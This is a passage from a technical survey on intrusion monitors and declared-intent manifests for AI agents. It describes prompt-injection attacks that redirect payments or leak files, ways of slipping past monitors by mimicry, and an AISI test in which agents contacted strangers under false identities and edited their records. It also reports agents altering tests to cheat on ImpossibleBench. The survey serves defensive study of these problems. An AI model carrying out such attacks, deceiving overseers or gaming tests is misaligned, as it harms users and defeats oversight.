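for *l* greater than μ. If file names have an average length of 20 characters and a variance of 25, a name of 30 characters gets a score of 0.25, which is unremarkable. A name of 120 characters gets 0.0025. Padding an argument can only lower the score further. A Bayesian network, a diagram of how the separate scores depend on one another, combines them into a probability that the call is anomalous, and the monitor raises an alarm above 50%.

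Mutz and colleagues tested this on recordings from a 1999 evaluation by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The monitor found all 25 attacks and raised 39 false alarms in 127,635 calls. Forrest's sequence method missed three attacks and raised 208 false alarms on the same data. On the research group's own mail server, after two days of training, the monitor raised 15 false alarms over five days and almost half a million calls. An administrator could probably tolerate three false alarms a day.

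The perfect detection score warrants some caution. All 25 attacks exploited buffer overflows, in which a program receives more data than it has reserved space for, and such attacks tend to produce long, strange arguments. Mutz and colleagues chose the features after studying how known attacks show up in arguments. They left out attacks that exploited an administrator's mistake in setting access rights, because these involve only normal use of the system and the monitor cannot detect them.

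Mutz and colleagues also tested the file-server attack that Wagner and Soto had started from. The monitor flagged 86 calls, and Mutz and colleagues argue that hiding the attack among harmless calls would not have removed any of these alarms, since the monitor checks each call separately. That is right for the original attack but may not hold for the variant that got past pH, because 84 of the 86 alarms came from the call that starts another program, and the variant did its damage without opening an interactive session. Inoue and Somayaji give a better reason to expect an alarm for the variant, which is that the harmless calls an attacker adds as padding often have very odd arguments. Mutz and colleagues do not claim to stop an attacker who also imitates normal arguments. They suggest running their monitor alongside a sequence monitor, so that an attacker has to get past both.

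### What the designs tolerate

Inoue and Somayaji compare these designs using sets of execution states, where a state includes the contents of memory, registers and devices. Let *S* be the set of all safe states. A monitor observes only a few features of a state, so each observation it accepts matches many states, some of which may be unsafe. Let *S*′ be the set of all states that match an observation the monitor accepts. An attack can go unnoticed if *S*′ contains an unsafe state, and a false alarm can occur if *S*′ is missing any state in *S*.

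Now take two monitors that observe the same features, one learned from past runs and one derived from code. Everything that appears in an attack-free training run is something the code allows, so the learned monitor's *S*′ lies inside the other one's. The policy derived from code therefore permits at least as many mimicry attacks as the learned profile. This seems to contradict experience, since the policies derived from code were harder to imitate. Inoue and Somayaji's explanation is that these policies observed far more. They estimate how many different observations each design can make:

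| What the monitor records | Possible observations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Each call with its place in the program | *ac* | 10,000 |
| Pairs of calls within a window | *wc*² | 15,000 |
| Each call with all functions in progress | *cn*ʰ | 500 billion |

*c* is the number of different system calls, *a* the number of places that make a system call, *w* the window length, *n* the number of places that call a relevant function, and *h* the maximum stack depth. The example assumes *c* = 50, *a* = 200, *w* = 6, *n* = 100 and *h* = 5.

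No realistic amount of training could cover 500 billion observations, so a learned monitor of this kind would raise false alarms for a long time. A policy derived from code does not have this problem. Learned models of arguments also have very large numbers of possible observations. Inoue and Somayaji believe that false-alarm rates rise roughly in line with these numbers, though they concede that this is hard to tell from published data.

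Their main objection is that resistance to mimicry was the wrong target. Most of the attacks in Forrest's original experiments injected no code. They misused errors and dangerous features already in the programs, which a policy derived from the code necessarily permits. Only one of the successful attacks, a buffer overflow in sendmail's logging, could reasonably have used mimicry, and it was also the only one that such a policy could reasonably have caught. Somayaji and Forrest's learned monitor detected someone using a back door in the login program ssh because nobody had used it during training, although it was already in the program. A policy derived from the same copy of the program would have treated the back door as legitimate.

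Somayaji helped invent pH, so he is hardly a neutral judge, but the argument is sound regardless of who makes it. Inoue and Somayaji prefer to combine several simple profiles, each based on different observations. If any profile can raise the alarm, an adversary has to stay within the intersection of their permitted sets. The false alarms also add up, so each profile should be tuned to raise few.

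### Policies that people write

People can also write the rules themselves. Ben-Cohen and Wool (2008), in *Korset*, say that learned policies raise false alarms that keep requiring a user's attention, while writing policies by hand is tedious and demanding. *Korset* derives policies from code automatically, but the systems that came into wide use on Linux and OpenBSD rely on rules that people write.

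Systrace, which Niels Provos presented in 2003, was meant to reduce the work. It records what a program does, proposes rules that cover both the calls and their arguments, and asks the user about anything the rules do not cover. A written rule can express limits that a sequence monitor cannot, such as permission to read files in only one directory. The weakness is that a user who is trying to get a program to work has a strong incentive to answer yes, and each yes makes P larger.

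Linux's seccomp lets a program's developer decide which system calls to allow. In its original strict mode, a program can do little more than read and write files that are already open, and exit. In filter mode, which Linux added in 2012, the developer supplies a small filter that checks the number of each system call and the numerical values of its arguments. A program passes a file name to the operating system as a pointer, which the filter cannot follow, so the filter can limit the program to opening files for reading but cannot limit it to a particular folder. A program can add more filters but never remove one, and any program it starts inherits them.

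OpenBSD's pledge, which dates from 2015, is the closest ancestor of the declared-intent manifest. A program declares the broad kinds of operation it still needs, such as basic input and output, reading files by name, or using the network. From then on the operating system kills the program if it attempts anything else. The program can call pledge again, but only to give up more. A typical program starts with fairly wide rights, opens the files and connections it needs, and then keeps only the right to use what is already open. If P₀ is the permitted set at the start and P₁, P₂ and so on are the sets after each further pledge, then

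P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ …

An intruder who takes over the program late finds very little left to use.

The companion call unveil limits which files a program can access, just as pledge limits which kinds of operation it can perform. The first call to unveil hides the whole file system except for one named path and specifies whether the program may read, write, create or execute there. The program can add other paths until it locks the list, so the rule that rights can only shrink applies fully once the list is locked.

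These declarations take a few lines of code and add almost no running time. They produce no statistical false alarms, although the program will crash if the developer forgets to declare something it legitimately needs. However, the declarations are coarse. A program that keeps the right to use the network and read files can send any file it can read to any address, in any order and any number of times. Another weakness is that when a program starts another one, the new program begins without a pledge unless the developer has specified limits for it.

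Pledge is trustworthy mostly because the program's author decides what to declare long before an intruder arrives, and a careful author places the declaration before the code that handles outside input. The declaration is not reliable evidence about a program whose author is dishonest.

### Control-flow integrity and attacks on data

All of these designs check a program when it asks the operating system for something. Control-flow integrity, which Abadi, Budiu and colleagues introduced in 2005, puts the check inside the program. Most jumps in compiled code have a fixed destination, but for some the program reads the destination from memory, for example when a function returns to the code that called it. An intruder who can overwrite that memory can redirect the program. A compiler or a rewriting tool therefore works out the legitimate destinations in advance and adds a check before each such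 jump. The program stops if the destination is not among them.

Control-flow integrity excludes runs that jump into an intruder's own code, or into the middle of existing code that the program would never have entered from that point. Shu and colleagues point out that it has the same effect as a monitor that treats every legal path through the program as normal, except that control-flow integrity stops an illegal jump instead of just reporting it. It still admits every harmful run that stays on legal paths. Their example is a brute-force attack, in which someone guesses passwords thousands of times and follows the ordinary login path each time.

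An intruder can also change a program's data without tampering with any jumps. For example, a login program might check a password, store the result in memory as 0 or 1, and read it a moment later to decide whether to open a session. An intruder who can change the 0 to a 1 gets a session without the right password. Control-flow integrity does not prevent this, because it allows the jump to the branch that opens a session whatever password was typed. The counterpart in agents is branch steering, where untrusted content moves an agent onto a harmful branch that its plan already contains.

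Chen, Xu and colleagues argued in 2005 that attacks on data are a realistic threat, and that monitors based on system calls cannot detect them. Inoue and Somayaji accept this for policies derived from code but not for learned profiles, which can reveal the attack if the altered data eventually makes the program do something unusual. A learned profile would probably not help in the login example, because login programs routinely open sessions. It might help later, if the intruder uses the session in a way that no ordinary user does.

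Shu and colleagues go further and conclude that an attacker can always construct a mimicry attack against any real monitor, because a perfect one would take exponential time to build. This is convincing as a claim about what monitors can distinguish, since any monitor that leaves something out will treat some different runs as the same. But it does not follow that an attacker can achieve every harmful goal. Two runs that the monitor confuses may both be harmless, and the accounts agent's original manifest did rule out payments to unlisted accounts, as long as nobody else could change the ledger. Defenders can reasonably hope to exclude particular kinds of harm, even if they cannot exclude all of them.

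### From fixed programs to agents

Wagner and Dean could promise no false alarms because a program's code determines what it can do, whoever is using it. An agent's code is mostly a loop around a language model, so analyzing it would produce a policy that permits every available tool, at any time, with any arguments. Giffin and colleagues' analysis is similarly unsuited to interpreted languages, because a general-purpose interpreter runs whatever script it is given, and the interpreter's own code reveals little about that script.

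The limits on an open-ended agent therefore have to come from its task. The idea of narrowing a policy at each start carries over well, with the user's request replacing the configuration file. However, a blocked action is no longer certain evidence that something has gone wrong, as it is when a program strays from a correct policy derived from its code. The agent may have found a sensible way of doing the job that the manifest's author did not think of.

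Monitoring overhead is less of a problem for agents than it was for programs. Shu and colleagues report that tracing a program's internal activity can more than double its running time, while industry usually tolerates a slowdown of at most 5%. As of 2015, they knew of no commercial product that went beyond finite automata built on system calls. One mail program on Mutz and colleagues' server made over 400,000 system calls in five days, whereas an agent paying the week's invoices might make a few dozen tool calls, each of which already has to wait for a language model. A monitor therefore has time to check every argument of every call against the ledger and everything the agent has done so far.

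Exact checks of arguments should transfer well to AI agents, but statistical checks probably will not. A statistical check can catch a buffer overflow because the overflow leaves a file name hundreds of characters long. An injected instruction to pay a criminal leaves a bank account number with the usual length, characters and structure, so only a comparison with a list of approved accounts shows that anything is wrong.

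The one-way rule in pledge would suit agents too. An accounts agent that has finished paying invoices and needs to look something up on the web could give up its right to make payments before it opens the first page. Instructions on the page could then no longer lead it to move money. Deciding what to declare is harder for an agent than for an OpenBSD program, because OpenBSD's developers can read the program, list its needs and correct the list when a test run crashes. Nobody can do this for a task an agent has never done before, and a manifest's author who is unsure what the agent will need has a strong incentive to allow a little more.

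## Who writes the manifest and how narrow it is

Over-declaration means granting an agent more permissions than its task needs. Each surplus permission enlarges the permitted set P and may allow a harmful sequence that a narrower manifest would have excluded. How much manifest authors over-declare depends on what they know when they write and who can influence them. Published designs use four kinds of author.

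| Author | What the author knows | Who can corrupt the declaration | Typical breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planner that sees only the user's request | The request and the tool descriptions | Whoever writes the tool descriptions | Narrow on tools, often open on arguments |
| A person who authorizes each task | What the task is for and which files are sensitive | Anyone who can mislead or tire that person | Depends on the person's care and on the settings available |
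| The agent, while it works | The request and everything it has read so far | Anyone whose text the agent reads | Precise if the agent cooperates, unlimited if it does not |
| The supplier of a tool | What the tool's code does, but not the user's task | A dishonest supplier | Wide enough for every customer's use |

### A planner that sees only the request

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, keep the author of the manifest away from anything the agent retrieves. A separate language model, the planner, receives only the user's request *I* and the definitions of the available tools *T*. Before the agent acts, the planner writes down the actions that the request calls for:

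*S*ref = Planner(*I*, *T*) = {*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ}

Each action consists of a tool's name and its arguments. When the agent proposes an action, the monitor compares it with this reference set:

1. If the tool and its arguments exactly match an action in the set, the agent may go ahead.
2. If the tool does not appear in the set at all, the monitor blocks the action.
3. If the tool appears but the arguments differ, another language model, the verifier, decides whether the difference is harmless.

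The verifier is necessary because two models rarely write an argument exactly the same way. The planner might put "last_week" where the agent puts "lastweek".

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attack cases. To keep the model's built-in resistance to attacks from affecting the results, they told the agent to obey any command it found in a tool's output. PlanGuard cut the attack success rate from 72.8% to zero. Exact matching without the verifier also stopped every attack, but it produced false positives in 27% of harmless runs in the direct-harm part of the benchmark and 38% in the data-theft part. Adding the verifier lowered the overall false-positive rate to 1.49%.

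The perfect score is probably due largely to the benchmark's design. It has 17 user tools and 62 attacker tools, and 17 × 62 is 1,054, the number of cases, so each case seems to pair a tool the user needs with a different one the attacker wants. Checking the tool's name is enough to stop such an attack. A harder test would be a payment to the wrong account when the user had asked for a payment, because only the verifier could catch it.

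Gong and Deng concede that the planner cannot check details the request leaves open. If the user writes "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can work out that the agent will make a payment, but not to whom or how much. They argue that an attacker would find it hard to smuggle a message to the verifier through a tool's arguments, because tools reject badly formed dates and amounts, but they did not test this with an attack. The verifier also reads the reasoning the agent wrote before acting. That reasoning has no fixed format and an invoice could have influenced it, so the isolation protects the reference set but not every decision that depends on it.

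Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SIEVE*, record more about where arguments should come from. From the request and the tool descriptions, a language model draws an intent graph, in which each node is an expected tool call and each arrow an allowed next step. For each argument, the graph specifies a fixed value from the request, a particular field of an earlier tool's output, or an earlier output as a whole if nobody can tell in advance which part will matter. In the accounts agent's graph, the payee's account would be a field in the result of the ledger lookup, which ordinary code can check. The amount would come from somewhere in the text of the invoice, which code cannot check. The payment would therefore go to a second layer, which calculates a score:

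*S* = 0.7 *S*causal + 0.1 *S*sem + 0.1 *S*prov + 0.1 (1 − *S*risk)

*S*causal is a language model's estimate of whether the task needs the action. *S*sem measures how closely the agent's justification resembles the request, *S*prov rates the source of the information, and *S*risk is a fixed rating of how much damage the tool could do. The action goes ahead if the total is 0.8 or above and fails if it is 0.5 or below; in between, the user decides. Transferring money has the maximum risk of 1, so if the other scores were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the total would be 0.63 + 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.76 and the user would have to confirm. The fraudulent €480 invoice would presumably score about the same as an honest one.

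Liang and colleagues tested SIEVE on AgentLure, a benchmark of tasks whose details the agent has to discover along the way. With SIEVE, 19 of 320 attacks succeeded (5.94%), compared with 33.1% without a defense. The rate rose to 7.5% when another model, which knew the scoring policy, rewrote the attacks. In all 19 of the original attacks that succeeded, the user had told the agent to follow instructions in an outside source, and the attacker had completely replaced those instructions. One user asked the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar entry, which the attacker had changed to sharing a budget file with an outsider. A request like this effectively lets anyone who can edit the calendar write part of the manifest.

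### Before or after the agent reads

Let *q* be the user's request and *c* the content that the agent reads. If the author fixes the manifest before the agent reads anything, the permitted set is P(*q*), and an attacker has to find a harmful sequence inside it. If the author writes the manifest afterwards, the permitted set is P(*q*, *c*), and the attacker has a say in *c*. Mimicry is then possible if there is any text the attacker could plant for which

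P(*q*, *c*) ∩ H ≠ ∅

For example, an invoice might state that the supplier has changed banks. If the manifest's author believes this and adds the new account, the monitor will allow the payment.

Fixing the manifest early prevents this but can stop the agent from doing legitimate work. Liang and colleagues also tested IPIGuard, which confines an agent to a graph of tool calls drawn up in advance. With IPIGuard, 2.81% of attacks succeeded, fewer than with SIEVE, but the agent completed only 42.5% of its tasks when there was no attack. With SIEVE it completed 97.5%, because SIEVE can approve a step that the original graph did not include.

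Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, look for a middle way. A language model writes an initial policy from the request alone and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that a policy *P* allows. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together, checks whether the proposed policy *P*′ satisfies

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

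A change to the manifest that only narrows the agent's rights takes effect automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's rights can therefore only shrink, as they do with OpenBSD's pledge.

In the main example, a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a certain email. The initial policy only lets the agent search for that email, which contains instructions to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to Slack, a workplace chat service. Reading more emails and posting to Slack are expansions, so somebody has to approve them. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, and the policy narrows to allow messages only to that name. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction fools the model that writes the policy, sending email would be another expansion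 and would need approval.

Shi and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded and how many tasks the agent still completed, but they did not score the policies for accuracy, for example by comparing them with policies written by experts. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 39.9% without a defense and 2.5% with only the initial policy. It fell to 1.0% when the system updated the policy and approved every expansion automatically, presumably because narrowing the policy blocked more attacks than expanding it let through. It was 0% when a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to check. But the experiment assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject a malicious address, so the 0% rate may not hold for ordinary users.

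They also removed two attacks that steer the agent from one legitimate hotel to another, arguing that an attacker who controls the listings could simply change them. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it excludes cases where the task permits the harmful action. On another benchmark, ASB, 3.9% of attacks still succeeded, mostly because the attacker's tools had names and descriptions very similar to those of tools the task needed.

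*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that adversarial text in a tool's output may cause Progent's updates to loosen restrictions. With the solver in place, an update can loosen restrictions only if someone approves the expansion or a setting approves all expansions automatically. In tests with automatic approval, three kinds of attack on the update process raised the success rate only slightly.

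Narrowing a policy can also fail to protect the user. If the lookup in the Slack example had returned the attacker's name, the solver would have accepted a policy that lets the agent write only to the attacker, because the previous policy allowed any recipient. The check keeps later policies within earlier ones, so it protects the user only to the extent that the earlier policy was narrow.

### A person who authorizes each task

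Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, leave the final decision to a human. Their contract covers files and folders on a Linux machine, and setting it up takes five steps:

1. The person keeps a list of assets that need protection.
2. For each new task, a language model proposes a setting for every asset: "allow" adds no restriction, "deny" forbids access, and "no_egress" lets a program read the asset but then cuts the program off from the network.
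3. The person confirms or changes each setting.
4. The system creates a process for the task but holds it at a gate. A privileged program checks that every asset has exactly one setting, installs the contract in the operating-system kernel and reads it back.
5. The gate opens and the agent starts work. If any check fails, the gate stays shut.

The kernel uses a form of taint tracking, which means it marks restricted data and carries the mark to anywhere the data might have gone. The task cannot remove a mark. If a program reads a no_egress file and writes to a second file, any program that reads the second file also loses its network access.

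Cui and colleagues defined 19 security properties and tested the system against each one 30 times. All 570 runs passed. In one test, a program opened a network connection before reading a restricted file, and the kernel let it send data before it read the file but not after. In another, the task did not start after any of six faulty or interrupted set-ups. One test confirmed the known limit that a folder rule covers items 31 levels below the folder but not 32. The protection slowed file-heavy workloads by about 12–13% on a virtual machine and 36–62% on a physical one.

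These runs began with settled contracts, so they are good evidence that the kernel enforces a contract, but not that people write good ones. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a person may leave out an asset or choose too permissive a setting, and that measuring this would take user studies. Research on phones gives some reason for concern. Felt and colleagues reported in 2012 that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions while installing an Android app, and that 3% of people in an online survey correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. ContractWarden requires more of its users, who must decide about every listed asset for every task.

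A careful person can also over-declare because the available settings are too coarse. Suppose the owner of the accounts agent wants to keep the supplier ledger from leaking. ContractWarden cannot allow some network destinations and forbid others, so "no_egress" would let the agent read the ledger but stop it from contacting the bank. The owner would have to choose "allow", which would let the agent send the ledger anywhere.

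### The agent as its own author

Some of what a manifest's author needs to know is easiest to learn while doing the work. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. These files contained 1,127 rules for which compliance leaves some trace in files, commands or network connections. Only 26.4% spelled out everything a monitor would need. Another 64.2% depended on knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and 9.4% depended on knowledge of the current task, such as whether the user had approved an exception.

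ActPlane therefore lets the agent write rules while it works, and the operating-system kernel enforces them. The agent can add restrictions for itself and the programs it starts, but it cannot weaken a rule that was in force before it began. Zheng and colleagues make safety claims only for those earlier rules. They describe the agent's own rules as "compliance assistance", which assumes an agent that makes mistakes but wants to comply. An agent with a forbidden aim, or one that an injected instruction has taken over, can choose not to declare any restrictions.

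Their main safety result also comes from rules that the working agent did not write. They used 361 workplace tasks that call for something unsafe, such as sending out credentials or wiping a system's configuration. Without protection, the agent did the unsafe thing in 106 of them. A separate model then wrote rules from each task's description before the agent started, and these stopped 78 of the 106, or 74%. The rules also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without them. In most of the remaining failures, the harm was in a message, in the contents of a file or inside a service that the kernel could not observe.

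A smaller trial tested rules written during the work. Over 21 coding tasks, an agent submitted 110 changes to the rules for itself or for a second agent it supervised. The compliance score rose by 2.8 points compared with no enforcement, and the scores for doing what the user asked and for implementation and testing rose by almost 10. This suggests such rules help a cooperative agent stay on task, but nobody in the trial was trying to corrupt the rules.

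### The supplier of a tool

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) has the people who know a tool's code write its manifest. In this design, which borrows from Android, each Model Context Protocol server comes with a manifest of the general capabilities it needs, such as reading files or making outgoing network connections. When the server starts, the user specifies details such as which folder it may read and which web address it may contact. The server runs in a container, an isolated environment that blocks everything else.

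Few servers have such a manifest today, so Bühler and colleagues had language models write them from the code and documentation of 296 popular servers. According to these manifests, 83.1% of servers need outgoing network access and 74.1% need to read files. So at least 57% need both, which is enough to read a document and send it to a stranger. For these servers, the list of capabilities gives little protection by itself, and the rest depends on the folders and addresses that the user fills in.

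To check the manifests, Bühler and colleagues sent 96 of them to the servers' maintainers. About three quarters never replied. Seventeen maintainers accepted the manifest and four rejected it, which gives the reported accuracy of 80.9%. Four more were still discussing theirs. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests matched the handwritten ones on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions, or 96.4%. Easy decisions raise that figure, because most servers obviously do not need a microphone or Bluetooth. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Of the 29 errors, 23 were omissions, so these models were more likely to leave out a capability than to add an unnecessary one.

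Whether an omission is dangerous depends on the system's default. AgentBound blocks whatever the manifest leaves out, so a missing capability makes the tool fail and somebody will probably notice. ContractWarden and ActPlane restrict only what somebody has listed, so a file they forgot stays accessible and nothing draws attention to it.

AgentBound stopped nine attacks in which a malicious server tried to reach files, programs or addresses outside its manifest. In one, an attacker had altered a maps server to contact a different address. The manifest came from the server's original version, so it did not list that address. A dishonest supplier could have listed it from the start, although an attentive user might have refused it.

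Attacks that stayed within the declared capabilities got through, as Bühler and colleagues expected. In one attack, a time server's description contained a hidden instruction to redirect cryptocurrency payments made with another tool. The time server did nothing beyond its manifest, and the payment tool contacted only an address it was allowed to use. PlanGuard's planner also reads such descriptions, so a dishonest supplier might be able to influence PlanGuard's manifest too.

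### How common over-declaration is

Android apps have declared their permissions for well over a decade, and researchers have compared those declarations with the code. In *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Felt, Chin and colleagues analysed 940 apps and found that about a third requested permissions they did not need. More than half of these apps had only one surplus permission, so most developers were apparently trying to get the list right. Felt and colleagues attributed much of the problem to poor documentation, which left developers guessing which permission a function required. Wei, Gomez and colleagues followed apps through successive versions and reported in 2012 that they tended to become more over-privileged. Developers have no particular reason to remove a surplus permission, because it causes no visible trouble, while a missing one breaks the app at once.

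These studies probably understate the problem for agents, because they compare permissions with everything an app's code can do. By this standard, a messaging app that can take photographs needs the camera, even if a user only sends text. A manifest for one task should meet a stricter standard. The accounts agent's software may well be able to edit the ledger, but paying this week's invoices does not require that.

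Agent tools often lack a reliable statement of what their code does. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compares the descriptions of publicly available tools with their code and reports that some of the mismatches conceal unsafe behaviour. It does not assume bad intent, since a developer may change the code without updating the description, or may never have described the code fully. A person or model that relies on such a description to write a manifest can unknowingly grant access.

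An accurate description may still be too vague to limit anything. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) gives the example of a tool described as preparing local files, with no mention of which folders it may use. Code that reads every folder on the machine would fit that description. The paper's detector therefore infers the narrowest reasonable access for each tool from its description and configuration, then runs the tool to see whether arguments chosen by an attacker can make it exceed that access. The inferred limit is a guess about what the supplier meant, but it gives the monitor something to enforce.

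### Unrestricted internet access in a security test

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had a serious case of agents with wider access than their intended task required. The institute ran agents through a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using several models (AISI, 2026). In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

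In the most elaborate case, an agent looked up the maintainers of a real open-source project, created false identities and pressed one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and, as far as the institute knows, caused no real-world harm.

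For this test, the institute enabled internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Some prompts were also misconfigured. The rate of 10 runs in 122 therefore does not estimate how often agents behave like this in ordinary use. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that the agents had been asked to hack and did so. That explains much of the behavior, but in some runs agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended.

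None of the agents broke out of its sandbox. The access that the institute had granted already let them contact strangers, although doing so was outside the purpose of the test. A manifest that listed only the challenge's own machines would have blocked the contact with the maintainer, whatever the agent's reasons. It would also have kept the agents from looking things up on the web, which might have lowered the capabilities that the institute wanted to measure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that the institute now recommends that evaluators justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and that they watch each test as it runs.

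## Checking the declaration against what actually runs

A manifest that lists only a test's own machines will keep an agent away from other people's machines if the monitor detects every connection the agent opens. That depends on where the monitor runs. A monitor of tool calls has no information about what a tool does once it starts, so it can miss connections the tool opens. A monitor in the kernel has little information about an action's purpose.

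### Where to observe the agent

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, compares four places for the check. AARM is a specification and not a working system, so the comparison rests on argument rather than measurement. For the accounts agent's €320 payment, the four places would offer roughly this:

| Where the check runs | What it can observe | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
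| A gateway between the agent and its tools | The tool, the payee and the amount | Anything that bypasses the gateway, such as a shell command, and the owner's request unless other software passes it on |
| Code inside the agent's own software | The same, plus the owner's request and the model's reasoning | Tools called through code that nobody connected to the check |
| The operating-system kernel | A program sending encrypted data to the bank's server | The payee, the amount and the purpose |
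| The servers of a company that hosts the agent | Whatever the company passes on | Whatever it leaves out |

The kernel is the hardest of these to get around, because an attacker would have to compromise the kernel itself or run outside the monitored machine. The semantic gap is also widest there. Someone has to infer from requests to open, write and connect that the agent is emailing a customer list, and Errico argues that the information needed for this isn't available at that level. AARM therefore lets a kernel monitor enforce outright bans, such as no connections to a known malicious address, but does not accept it as the only check when a decision depends on what the user asked for.

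Tool-level checks can also miss what happens after a tool starts running. *Agent-Warden* (2026) points out that a record of tool calls may omit scripts an agent writes while it works, compiled programs, and the further programs they start. The record might show only that the agent ran a script. Errico similarly treats tools as partly trusted, because AARM can limit which tools an agent calls and with what arguments, but cannot stop a tool from misbehaving once it runs.

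The lookup tool that changes the bank details it looks up passes a tool-level check for this reason. If the tool runs on the company's own machine, a kernel monitor can detect it writing to the ledger file, which a lookup doesn't need to do. If the tool runs on its supplier's server, the kernel monitor can detect only an encrypted connection to that server, so neither the tool-level check nor the kernel monitor catches the change.

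Several projects try to combine the two kinds of information using eBPF, a Linux technology that runs small, verified programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. Argus, the system in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), matches events in the agent's software with the resulting operating-system actions. *AgentLoupe* (2026) describes a tool that reads the agent's exchanges with its language model before they are encrypted, creates a label for each exchange, and attaches the label to the files and other resources the agent then touches. An investigator can then trace a changed file to the exchange that led to the change. But the label records the model's input and output, which could include an injected instruction or a misleading explanation.

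A check is also of little use if the agent can interfere with it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the language model to an untrusted user, its tools to system calls, and the software that runs the agent to a kernel. The paper examines four popular agents that run on a user's own machine and accept third-party extensions. A real kernel has higher privileges than the programs it controls. But in all four agents, including one designed with security as its main goal, the code that controlled access to files ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed input. An attacker who took over the input-processing code could therefore presumably tamper with the file access controls.

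### Turning a declared purpose into system-call limits

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTKERNEL*, propose to use both levels in sequence. They argue that checks on tool calls alone are easy to bypass, because a tool with acceptable arguments can still start another program or open undeclared files. Checks on system calls alone cannot tell a file write that serves the user from one that follows poisoned information. Their design handles each tool call in five steps:

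1. Fixed rules compare the call with the permissions the tool has declared and with the limits set for the agent.
2. If the rules cannot settle the matter, a language model judges whether the action fits the user's goal, and may ask a human.
3. A privileged program works out which files, network addresses and name lookups this particular call needs, and installs them in the kernel as an allowlist before the tool starts.
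4. The allowlist covers the tool and every program it starts. The privileged program pauses any process that goes beyond it.
5. Afterwards, another component compares the agent's stated plan with the record of what ran, looking for missing, extra or reordered steps and for actions that the model claims to have taken but did not.

The permissions come from several parties, and the design keeps only what all of them grant:

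*S*eff = *S*dev ∩ *S*ops ∩ *S*ctx

*S*dev is what the agent's developer allows, *S*ops is what the organization running it allows, and *S*ctx is what the current situation allows. The agent may do only what all three allow, so a careless setting by one party cannot widen what the others permit. Zou and colleagues also intersect the permissions of the tools that an agent combines in one workflow. Taken literally, this could stop some workflows from running at all. If the lookup tool may only read the ledger and the payment tool may only contact the bank, the tools share no permissions, so the workflow would have none.

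With a suitable allowlist, the dishonest lookup tool could read the ledger but not write to it. This works only if the declared permissions are narrow, and a dishonest supplier would probably declare that the tool needs write access. The allowlist also wouldn't stop a payment to the wrong supplier, because the payment tool contacts the same bank server whoever gets the money. Only the rules or the language model in the first two steps could prevent that.

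Nobody has yet shown that AgentKernel works. Zou and colleagues write that its performance and security have yet to be measured under realistic workloads, and they have not formally verified its guarantees. Those guarantees depend on the agent having no other route to its models, tools and storage, such as a password left in a file, and whoever installs the system must ensure this. Other projects have tested kernel enforcement of fixed rules with good results, so that part of the design is plausible. It is less certain whether software can reliably translate a purpose into a list of files and addresses that is neither too wide nor too narrow.

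### Asking the agent what each command is for

Tool calls and system calls don't include the agent's purpose, so a monitor could ask the agent for it and compare the answer with what happens. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) builds this check into the software that runs a coding agent. Its example is a command that disables one line of a test file. The agent may be running a brief experiment or switching off a test that its code cannot pass, and the command is the same in both cases.

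EPISTEME refuses to run a shell command unless the model also supplies a reason of at least 20 characters and one of seven types:

| Declared type | Meaning | May change files |
|---|---|---|
| Collect-info | Look at something to understand it | No |
| Test-hypothesis | Run an experiment to check a belief | No |
| Verify | Repeat a known check on finished work | No |
| Setup | Prepare the environment | Yes |
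| Change-state | Make a lasting change that is part of the result | Yes |
| Revert | Undo an earlier change that proved wrong | Yes |
| Cleanup | Remove temporary files the agent created | Yes |

The software fingerprints every file in the agent's workspace before and after each call. If a command declared as a read-only type changes a file, the declaration was false. A "revert" declaration is also false if the command touches a file that no earlier change-state call had altered, and a "cleanup" declaration is false if the command creates or modifies files or deletes one the agent did not make. Suspicious wording in a command produces only a warning, because a command to delete a missing file changes nothing, while a harmless-looking script can write anywhere in the workspace. The commands run without network access and cannot make lasting changes outside the workspace, and the agent cannot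 access the log.

To test this, Bobadilla and colleagues used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. An agent can pass only by cheating, so the right response is to report the faulty test. Two models with publicly available weights attempted 206 tasks each. Server errors and timeouts removed 12 of the 412 runs. The agent cheated in 49 of the remaining 400, altering the tests in 16 runs and fitting its code to the faulty tests in 33.

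| | Qwen3-235B | Mistral Large 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
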